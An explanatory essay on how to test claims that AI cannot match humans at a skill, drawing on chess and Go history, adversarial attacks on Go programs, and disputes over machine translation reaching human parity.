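# Testing claims that AI cannot match humans at a skill

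## What a claimed ceiling says and what could refute it

A ceiling claim is a claim that AI systems of a given kind cannot reach a stated level at a stated skill. People have made such claims for about as long as digital computers have existed, and wrong ones have consequences. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, the computer scientist Samuel Bowman (2021) argued that researchers who understate what language systems can do leave society badly prepared for the effects and lose the trust of operators who can see the systems working.

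Alan Turing (1950) made an early collection of ceiling claims about machines, in the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". His contemporaries' examples of X included having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. The last resembles Ada Lovelace's older objection that a machine does only what people order it to do. Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for these claims. He guessed that they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one. He called this scientific induction, and compared it to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Turing also thought that many of the limits people had noticed came from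 small storage capacity. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare.

This explains why people believed the claims, but a claim believed for bad reasons can still be true. Before testing a claim, it helps to know what it rules out.

### Four claims in the same words

"AI cannot do X" can mean at least four things:

- no machine can do X, whatever its design;
- this method of building machines cannot lead to X;
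- the systems that exist today cannot do X;
- no system will do X before a given date.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no machine will ever have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an intelligence as broad as a human being's. They reason that computers run mathematical descriptions of things, and that mathematics cannot adequately describe a human being living among other people because the behaviour of such a system is not ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Across many players, the average growth factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05 per round, a gain of 5%. For a single player over many rounds, it is about √(1.5 × 0.6)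 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. The guarantees of machine learning assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. That assumption fails when the process is not ergodic, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no amount of data or computing will be enough.

The evidence that bears on such a claim is mostly argument about its premises. Landgrebe and Smith's argument has a gap, because losing a guarantee of success does not make failure certain. Human brains, which they regard as wholly material, cope with non-ergodic surroundings all the time. Landgrebe and Smith even grant that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, but they deny that anyone could obtain the description needed to do it. Their claim therefore depends on what people and training procedures are able to find.

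Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that test scores do little to support their thesis, which is "modal and universal". The flaws they document in popular benchmarks (fixed collections of test tasks on which developers compare their systems) weaken the case for general intelligence without showing that it is impossible. They do make one testable prediction, that machines will fail on sequences of text absent from their training material. This prediction looks doubtful. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who are also sceptics, acknowledge in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that language models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics, and those solutions could not have been in the training material because nobody had written them. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a closed world of explicit rules, unlike a conversation or a street, but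 they would then be conceding that absence from the training material does not determine where machines fail.

Some arguments about all machines rule out almost nothing. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) discusses a proof that no intelligence can outperform every other in every circumstance. The proof is compatible with a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, even though it seems to rule out AI altogether.

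A claim about a method is narrower, and sometimes it can be proved. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work on the transformer, the network design behind most language models. That work shows that a transformer which must answer at once cannot solve many problems that need a sequence of reasoning steps, but that each intermediate step it writes down before answering extends what it can compute. The theorem remains true, but the obstacle disappears once the system is allowed to write out its working. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made another claim of this type in 2020, that a system cannot learn meaning from training on the form of language alone. Bowman accepts this for some definitions of "meaning", but points out that nothing follows from it about how well such a system will translate, and that it does not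 cover systems also trained on images. Proofs about the method are relevant to a claim of this type, as are failures that persist while developers add data and computing power, but a success by some other method does not count against it.

Claims about today's systems are the easiest to test, but they also go out of date the fastest. In 2017 two researchers altered reading-comprehension passages in ways that made programs, but not people, answer wrongly. The best program they studied fell from 81 points out of 100 to 39 on the harder set. By 2019 a newer program scored 69 on that set, yet Bowman found later papers citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". He also looked at ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference, and none of them studied a system released after the summer of 2019. Later systems can do much better than the ones studied. On one test of working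 out what a pronoun refers to, the language model BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model with nearly the same architecture, scored 96%. Judging current systems by ones that are two or three years old repeats the induction Turing described, in which people judge what machines can do by those they have seen over a lifetime.

A claim that AI will not match humans at a skill before a given date is a forecast. If AI matches them sooner, the forecast is false; otherwise, we can't judge it until that date. If AI still hasn't matched them by then, the forecast was correct, but that is very weak evidence that AI never will.

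### What a success shows and what a failure shows

A single system that does something refutes the claim that no system can, provided there is good evidence that its answers are right, that it had not seen them beforehand, and that no person quietly supplied the hard part. A failure counts only against the system that failed, with the instructions, tools and time it had. Turing made this point about people who enjoy catching a machine in a mistake. They have beaten one machine, but there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines".

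Often the same kind of system succeeds under slightly better conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples before the test sentences, the models did as well as the people or better, including on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

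The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that passing one test does not establish a capacity, just as failing one does not prove its absence. One correct answer does refute the claim that no machine will ever get one of these right, but hardly anybody asserts that. Ceiling claims are about a level of skill, so refuting one takes performance at that level across the whole range of tasks. The level and the range must therefore be written down before anyone runs the test.

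### The fields of a testable claim

A testable ceiling claim specifies the class of system, the range of tasks, the resources allowed, the human comparison group, the threshold and the date. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet that comes close to specifying all six. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which sets out the terms, allows any AI system, with some tailoring to each task but not ten completely separate systems. The tasks range from following the plot of an unseen film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Four require the abilities of ordinary adults, two those of experts, and four those of the most proficient people alive. A reasonable budget is about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks per task. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight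 of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't.

Even with this much care, the range of tasks caused problems. One task was to turn "arbitrary" published proofs into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the two men narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas, all based on existing libraries of formal mathematics, and required success on all 20. The task involving "Pulitzer-caliber" books can't be fixed this way because it has no ground truth, meaning an answer or outcome against which to score a response. A panel with broad discretion has to judge the books instead.

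A claimed ceiling should specify the class of system more precisely than "AI". A model is the trained network. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and the two together can do things that the model alone cannot. The claim should also specify the resources used. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, recommends counting everything that goes into a solution, including data, computing and the human labour that developers tend to leave out. If "human-level performance" means the human average, about half the people who took the test fall below human level. Hernández-Orallo calls that threshold misleading and prefers to place a system within the whole distribution of human scores.

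The choice of threshold alone can reverse a verdict. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 1,600 puzzles. In each, the solver sees three examples of a change to a coloured grid, infers the rule, and applies it to ten new grids. The best model got 63% of the new grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Whether such a model "can solve these puzzles" depends on whether the claim is about single grids or full sets of ten.

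### Two versions of "AI cannot really see"

Davis made a version of this claim in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, written in the days of the 2020 language model GPT-3. He wrote that computer vision could match people at narrow tasks such as recognising digits, but was nowhere near them at identifying activities or the relations between objects in a photograph. The verdict therefore depended on the range of tasks. Even when the tasks are fixed, it can also depend on the resources, as in these two versions. In both, the claim is that no system in the class will reach the threshold by the date.

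| Field | Model alone | Model with scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Class of system | Any single model that accepts images | Any such model together with its scaffold |
| Range of tasks | New coloured-grid puzzles, shown only as images | The same |
| Resources | One attempt, no other software | One attempt, with freedom to write and run image-processing code |
| Human group | Adults recruited online who see the same images | The same |
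| Threshold | As many correct grids as the median participant | The same |
| Date | End of 2027 | The same |

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, came close to testing both versions of the claim. They used 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, the human-made set that Mondorf and colleagues later enlarged. People who saw the puzzles as images produced the correct grid 73% of the time. OpenAI's o3, at medium effort, did so 5.6% of the time from the images alone, and 29.2% when it could also write and run Python code. These scores would have refuted neither version, though several generations of models have followed o3 since. But changing one field, whether the model could run code, moved the score by more than 23 points. A better system could easily pass with code and fail without it, and sceptics and enthusiasts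 could then each cite a true result.

Which version is appropriate depends on the purpose of the test. Whether the system used code to help analyze the image matters to a psychologist who wants to know what the network perceives, but not to a factory manager who wants an inspection system. Both versions may also measure something besides sight, since o3 had to type its answer as a table of numbers and often got the size of the grid wrong. Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words, and with code available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the image puzzles and produced the right grid for 29.2%.

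### Results, and how a system reaches them

Some people who say that a machine cannot see or understand would not change their minds at any score, because their claim is about process and a score measures results. Turing wrote that when such people are told how a machine might do the thing in question, they feel that the method, being mechanical, is "really rather base". In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues now argue, somewhat similarly, that high scores come from increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation, and that approximation is not intelligence.

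Different processes can produce identical answers. Millière and Rathkopf compare a system that has learned a general algorithm for addition with one that looks up memorised sums in a table. Both score the same on the sums in the table. Something similar happened with the grid puzzles. When Beger and colleagues presented them as text, with a number for each colour, o3 got 77.1% right, more than people did. But in one puzzle, whose intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule fits the examples but depends on a numbering that the designers meant to be arbitrary. About 27% of o3's correct grids (with code available) came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. For people the figure was about 7%, though roughly another 19% of their rules were impossible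 to classify, and nobody has tried giving people the numbers instead of the pictures.

Mondorf and colleagues examined the models' internal representations of puzzles and found that these cluster more by the operation involved, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by the concepts the designers had in mind, such as inside and outside. The models had formed abstractions, but largely not the expected ones. Millière and Rathkopf warn against disqualifying models for such differences and argue that they should be judged by whether their procedures are general. A network might, for example, add better than any human by a procedure no human uses.

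A test can check generality. If Gemini's rule depends on colour numbers, renumbering the colours should break it, so the claim about process becomes a prediction about results. Armstrong and colleagues recommend deriving such predictions even from very philosophical arguments, as long as one looks for the most reasonable falsifiable version and doesn't make it weaker or stronger than its author would. Jefferson's demand probably has no such version. Turing suggested questioning the machine about its sonnet, as an examiner questions a student who may have learned the answers by rote. Good answers, kept up for long enough, would rule out a recording, but Jefferson still could not tell from them whether the machine had felt anything.

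## Chess and Go

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that good chess players rely on a kind of awareness that explicit rules cannot capture. He predicted that programs built from explicit rules would therefore stall. He was answering Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who had forecast in 1957 that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing.

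### Zeroing in and counting out

By 1965 Simon's forecast looked poor. The chess program he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, where quick success on simple tasks was followed by confident promises and then very little progress.

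Dreyfus begins his explanation for chess with a transcript of a player thinking aloud. The player notices that an opposing rook is undefended, then works through moves that might exploit it, a process Dreyfus called "counting out". A computer can count out, but the possible continuations multiply with every move, so a program has to discard most of them using heuristics, or rules of thumb. The heuristics of the day either discarded good moves or left too many to examine.

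Dreyfus thought that noticing the rook, which he called "zeroing in", was a different activity from counting. People apparently consider fewer than 100 positions per move, too few to find the rook by checking every piece and its defenders in turn. In his view, cues from all over the board, at the fringe of the player's consciousness, made one area look promising. He also asked why a player who could count quickly and accurately without being conscious of it would stop halfway and finish the job slowly and consciously.

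Dreyfus also argued that a chess program's rules for scoring positions run into circular definitions. To score a position, the program needs a definition of, say, "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on its defenders, on who has the initiative and on whether a forced mate is coming, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A programmer can avoid the circularity with crude definitions, which produce crude play, or refine the definitions until the program loops. At that point, Dreyfus wrote, the limits of such a program become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

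### What Dreyfus said about chess

According to a popular story, Dreyfus said that no computer could beat a ten-year-old at chess. The chess.com article *MacHack Attack* still repeats it. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traces the story to his report of the 1960 game, which retellings turned into a claim about all computers. His remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess likewise described the programs of 1965.

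Dreyfus's later account of his views on chess is too kind to him. The day after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, he told The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that he had said from the beginning that computers could, in principle, play world-champion chess. The 1965 report does allow that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, as they are in chess. But working through every possible game is hopeless in practice, since the mathematician Claude Shannon had put the number at 10¹²⁰ or more. The report lists chess and Go as "uncomputable games" and says that significant progress on activities of this type must wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only known example. In *Can Computers Ever Learn How to Be People?*, a review of Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do*, Gardner (1972) took him to believe that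 no digital computer would ever play grandmaster chess, which seems a fair reading of what Dreyfus expected in practice.

He was right about the near future. Simon's ten-year deadline passed in 1967 with no computer close to the championship, and the programs of the time did choose moves very differently from people. In one difficult tournament position, the best of them spent fifteen minutes considering 26,000 alternatives.

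### Papert's reply and the MacHack game

That program was MacHack, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Seymour Papert, an AI researcher there, arranged for Dreyfus to play it in 1967, and Dreyfus lost. The loss delighted AI researchers, but the game shows little about the limits of machines. A chess coach who went through the moves in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) judged Dreyfus to be a beginner. MacHack was rated 1400, the level of a good high-school player according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. The game did show that the report's description of chess programs had gone out of date within two years.

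*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) makes stronger objections. Papert complained that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm as evidence that every algorithm would fail, and never asked what a computer a thousand or a million times larger might do. He added that the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs.

Papert's best example concerns checkers, which computers already played well. Dreyfus had argued that checkers was easier for computers than chess because a program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. But even with only five legal moves per turn, there are 5²⁰ sequences of twenty moves, or about 95 trillion. A computer examining a million sequences a second would need three years to choose one move. Checkers programs, like chess programs, therefore had to leave most of the game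 unexamined, so their success could not show that chess was a different kind of problem.

The philosopher Bernard Williams found a flaw in the idea of "zeroing in" when he reviewed Dreyfus's 1972 book for The New York Review of Books. If the phrase means picking out what matters in a position, then saying that machines can't do it only restates that they can't solve the problem. If it means a certain experience that people have, machines may well lack it, but Dreyfus had not shown that they need it. Dreyfus replied there that he had never offered a proof of impossibility, only an explanation of why AI projects kept failing where they did. His reply is a reasonable defence of the explanation, but it leaves little support for a conclusion about all digital computers.

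### How Deep Blue won

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost 4–2 to world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. It won mainly by calculating possible sequences of moves.

A program of this type lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function then scores each position at that depth, using factors such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. Working backwards from these scores, the program assumes that each side picks its best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed result.

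With about 30 legal moves per turn, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) produces 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. A chess program can skip many of these, because once one reply shows that a move is worse than one already examined, the program can ignore the other replies to it. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the answer, and in the best case it cuts the 729 million positions to about 54,000. The growth is still exponential, but in that case the program can search roughly twice as deep with the same effort. Much of the remaining depth came from faster hardware. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* describes more than 200 special chips examining over 100 million moves per second.

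Deep search also weakens Dreyfus's argument about danger. A program with a fairly crude definition of danger can play out the captures and calculate which pieces survive, so it doesn't need a definition that covers every case in advance.

Human knowledge still contributed a good deal. Deep Blue stored 700,000 grandmaster games and favoured moves that strong players had often made, with good results, from the same position. Martin and Williams point out that Dreyfus's case against computer chess worked by elimination. A program could not search every game, there was no known formula for the winning move, and experts could not state their skill as rules. Such an argument fails if someone finds an option it left out, and nobody had listed using the experts' recorded moves directly, without asking for an explanation.

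The match also showed that good play is an unreliable guide to the process that produced it. The Washington Examiner reported that grandmasters watching the second game thought the machine played like one of the great human players. Kasparov was so shaken that he resigned a position he could probably have drawn.

A one-point margin over six games, though, is weak evidence that the computer was the stronger player. Kasparov's adviser Frederic Friedel blamed the loss on the pressure of facing an invisible opponent, and there was no third match. The result refuted the claim that no computer could beat the champion in a match, but it took another decade to establish that computers were generally better. In 2007 the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in *Higher Games*, an article in MIT Technology Review, that machines played better than any human.

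### Why Go was expected to take longer

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. As computers got better at chess, Go looked like the better test of intelligence. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, mentioned in *ComputerChess History* (1990) the hope that Go would become what chess had failed to become, the "Drosophila of artificial intelligence", meaning a standard subject for experiments, like the fruit fly in genetics.

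In July 1997, two months after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, told George Johnson of the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, perhaps longer, before a computer beat humans at Go. He added that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning.

There were two good reasons for such pessimism. First, Go offers about 250 legal moves per turn, against about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves instead of 80. That gives very roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, compared with 10¹²³ for chess on the same estimate. Second, nobody knew a simple way to score an unfinished game of Go, and faster hardware would not solve that problem for a program like Deep Blue. Counting the pieces is a decent start in chess, but Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value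 depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear until dozens of moves later.

In 2006, the programmer Rémi Coulom partly overcame the second obstacle by introducing Monte Carlo tree search. His program scored a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins, so no expert had to write down what a good position looks like. Programs improved quickly, but the best professionals still had to give them a head start of several stones. When Alan Levinovitz asked Coulom for a forecast in *Wired* in May 2014, he said it might take ten years for a computer to win without a head start, and that he didn't like making predictions.

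It took less than two years. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1.

### What AlphaGo changed

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They trained a neural network, the policy network, on 30 million positions from human games to predict the player's next move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of it by having it play against versions of itself, and used the improved copy's games to train a value network, which estimates from the board alone who will win.

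The tree search combined the policy and value networks. At each position it followed the move with the highest sum of its average result in the search so far and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). Here P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search had already tried it. The bonus first directed the search to moves the policy network gave a high probability, then shrank as the search tried them, so that their average results counted for more. When the search reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played from there to the end.

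AlphaGo's policy network narrowed down the moves to consider, and its value network scored positions, which nobody had been able to do with a hand-written formula. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

This looks a lot like zeroing in followed by counting out. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) make the comparison for AlphaGo's successors, which must have learned to distinguish essential from inessential features of a position, although they still consider far more positions than a human expert does. Combining the two processes also answers Dreyfus's question about why anyone would switch from one to the other. A quick judgement that is usually right is a good way to choose what to check, but checking is still needed because the judgement is sometimes wrong.

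Dreyfus therefore seems to have been right that strong play at Go within a feasible amount of search needs something besides hand-written rules, but he was wrong to claim in 1965 that digital computers could not supply it. By 1997 he had narrowed his claim. He told The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that a computer simulating the brain's neurons might well be intelligent, and that his target was programs that manipulate symbols by rules. AlphaGo's networks are only loosely modelled on neurons, but they are much closer to such a simulation than to a program of that kind, so AlphaGo does not refute the narrower claim.

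### Superhuman on average, beatable by a trick

KataGo, a free program built on similar principles, plays well above the level of the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This adversary learned by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, and eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

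The adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The trick also worked against other strong programs, and people can learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo.

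Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the trick | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against fresh attackers | 81% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood new ones. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

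"Better than humans at Go" can therefore mean two things. Average superiority means that a program's chance of winning, averaged over some stated group of opponents, is high. Worst-case superiority means that its chance of winning is high against every opponent. KataGo's average is close to 1 against professionals who play normally, but its worst case is below 0.03. Testing it against more ordinary opponents would have been unlikely to reveal this weakness, because almost nobody plays by accident in the way that exploits it.

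The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the attackers could play millions of games against a frozen program that never learned from its losses. A human champion would remember earlier games and adapt. People may also have blind spots that such an attack would find. Still, a professional would see this particular trap coming, so the program has a weakness that the people it beats do not share. Such a weakness matters little in a program that teaches Go, but a great deal in a system that has to stop attackers who can practise against a copy of it.

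### What a test designer can take from this

A test of a claim that AI cannot match humans at a skill should record the reason given for the limit. The reasons given for Go were accurate, but they described an obstacle for programs that search with hand-written evaluation. When a new method avoids the obstacle, the reason no longer supports the forecast, and a test designer who has recorded it can notice this before the next match.

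The designer also has to decide before the test whether to measure average or worst-case performance. Measuring the average requires a defined group of opponents or tasks and enough trials to give a stable figure. Six games against one champion are not enough. Measuring the worst case requires people or programs that are rewarded for making the system fail, with a stated budget and stated access to the system. A defence should be tested against attackers trained to beat it, since success against an older attack is weak evidence that it will stop a new one.

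The record can't support the broader conclusion that people who say machines can't do something are always proved wrong. A claim that computers will *never* do something can be refuted but never confirmed, so a list of the settled claims contains only failures, however good the forecasters were. Retelling biases the list further, as the story of the ten-year-old shows. Hardly anyone repeats Dreyfus's correct view that no computer would be champion by 1967.

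Some of these forecasts gave dates that were too early, and others gave dates that were too late. The table includes Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that he had told his students a year earlier to expect a long wait.

| Forecaster | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 (chess) | Within 10 years | About 40 years |
| McDermott, 1996 (chess) | Many years | About 1 year |
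| Hut, 1997 (Go) | Perhaps 100 years or more | About 19 years |
| Coulom, 2014 (Go) | Perhaps 10 years | Under 2 years |

Even these four forecasts are famous partly because they were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail. That would require collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and including the ones that turn out to be right.

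## Machine translation

Unlike chess or Go, translation has no rules that determine who won. Most passages have many good translations, so somebody has to judge them, and the choice of judges, texts and instructions can change the result. In 2018, researchers looking at the same translations disagreed about whether a machine had matched professional translators.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT, argued that machines would not get that far in the foreseeable future. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, imagined a story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." His argument has five steps:

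1. A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing tool or a playpen, because other languages use different words for them.
2. The words of the story do not settle this. Readers choose correctly because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.
3. Other sentences depend on other facts, so a machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", and the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.
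4. Nobody can put all this knowledge at a machine's disposal.
5. As long as such sentences occur at all, even rarely, a machine will need a human editor to match a qualified translator.

The first two steps hold up well. The second was a reply to the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field. Weaver had suggested that one could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers, because they bring knowledge of the world to the text.

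The third step is weaker than it looks because knowing an infinite number of facts does not require an infinite memory. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on, but as Bar-Hillel himself pointed out, people infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them. He added that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the same inferences. That is a much smaller claim than his statement that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen".

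The fourth step failed because Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to supply the knowledge deliberately, whereas language models acquire much of it by learning to predict words in very large collections of text. Few texts mention that a toy box is larger than a fountain pen, but many describe what people put into boxes, pockets and playpens, and a model that learns these patterns can use them to choose a meaning for "pen". The pronoun test on which DeBERTa scored 96% uses similar problems. Weaver was partly right, since the neighbouring words are often enough to identify a word's meaning if the machine has already learned from billions of others. Like Dreyfus on chess, Bar-Hillel had argued by elimination and dismissed the option that eventually worked. In his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), which includes the argument as an appendix, he also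 criticised the "overestimation of statistics".

Bar-Hillel's warning that partial success can look nearly complete has held up better. Suppose a program cuts the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty. That can still leave four words with three candidates each (3⁴ = 81), which is enough to ruin the sentence. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and thought a few percent would never be done. By 1962 he had dropped the reference to the foreseeable future, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators" (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

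### From the ALPAC report to neural networks

In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. Nelson (1967) explained in *Science* that the committee counted only translation done without human help.

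The evidence was partly economic. According to the translation company Pangeanic, the committee found human translation cheaper than machine translation for documents with more than 20 readers. In a summary of the report, Hutchins (1996) writes that one of its twenty appendices, an evaluation study by John Carroll, had as much impact as the 34-page report itself. But the committee admitted that it could not assess how difficult or costly it would be to have people correct machine output, as Bar-Hillel had recommended. Its conclusion about existing systems and the near future was reasonable, but it did not support Bar-Hillel's claim of "never".

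Few American institutions still had machine translation projects by 1967, though research did not stop. From about 1990, researchers increasingly replaced hand-written rules with statistics from parallel texts, meaning texts paired with their translations. A statistical system estimated how often one phrase translates another, and combined this with an estimate of how natural the resulting sentence was. In the mid-2010s neural networks took over. A neural system turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, then writes the translation one word at a time. It assigns a translation y of a source sentence x the probability

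p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

so each new word depends on the whole source sentence and on the words already written. Until about 2018, though, most such systems translated every sentence separately, with no access to the one before.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. They limited the claim to Chinese-to-English news and tested it on 2,001 sentences from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual competition.

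Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. To correct for strict and lenient raters, the researchers converted each rating to the number of standard deviations above or below that rater's average. They also included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters. Each set of translations received at least 1,827 ratings. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, a newly commissioned human translation 68.5, and Google Translate 54.1.

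Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human and machine scores. This definition makes parity easier to claim from a weak test, because fewer or less careful raters are less likely to detect a real difference. In three further samples of sentences, the human translation scored above every version of Microsoft's system, though not significantly. A stricter definition would set in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible and require evidence that the true difference is smaller.

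Microsoft released its translations and ratings, which allowed two other groups to re-examine the claim within months.

### How the verdict changed

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that judging translations one sentence at a time hid the machine's mistakes. They showed professional translators the human and machine versions side by side, either as isolated sentences or as whole articles, and asked which was better. On accuracy, the translators had no significant preference when judging sentences, but they preferred the human version when judging whole articles. Of the 178 article judgements that were not ties, 104 favoured the human version. If every judgement were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because several raters judged the same articles,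 so their judgements were not fully independent.

One article concerned an app for getting a parked car moved. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one sentence at a time cannot notice that the name changes.

Microsoft's raters had judged only accuracy. Läubli and colleagues also asked other translators which English text read better, without showing them the Chinese. They preferred the human version even for single sentences.

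Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a problem with the texts. Only half of the 2,001 sentences came from Chinese articles. The rest came from English articles that had been translated into Chinese for the competition, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. In samples of equal length, the original Chinese half had 13% more distinct words than the translated half.

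Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked the translations and could see the neighbouring Chinese sentences as they did so. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a method similar to chess rating systems. The table shows how each change affected the comparison. The percentages in the first row are shares of raters' preferences for accuracy, and the other rows give TrueSkill scores.

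| Change to the test | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole articles instead of single sentences | Human 41.4%, machine 49.5% | Human 52.0%, machine 37.0% |
| Professional translators instead of bilingual researchers | Human 1.32, machine 0.94 | Human 2.25, machine 1.20 |
| Original Chinese texts instead of texts translated from English | Human 0.77, machine 1.06 | Human 1.94, machine 1.20 |

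Only the differences in the right-hand column are statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, scoring 0.25 against 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even 0.25 is low, which shows how noisy such judgements are.

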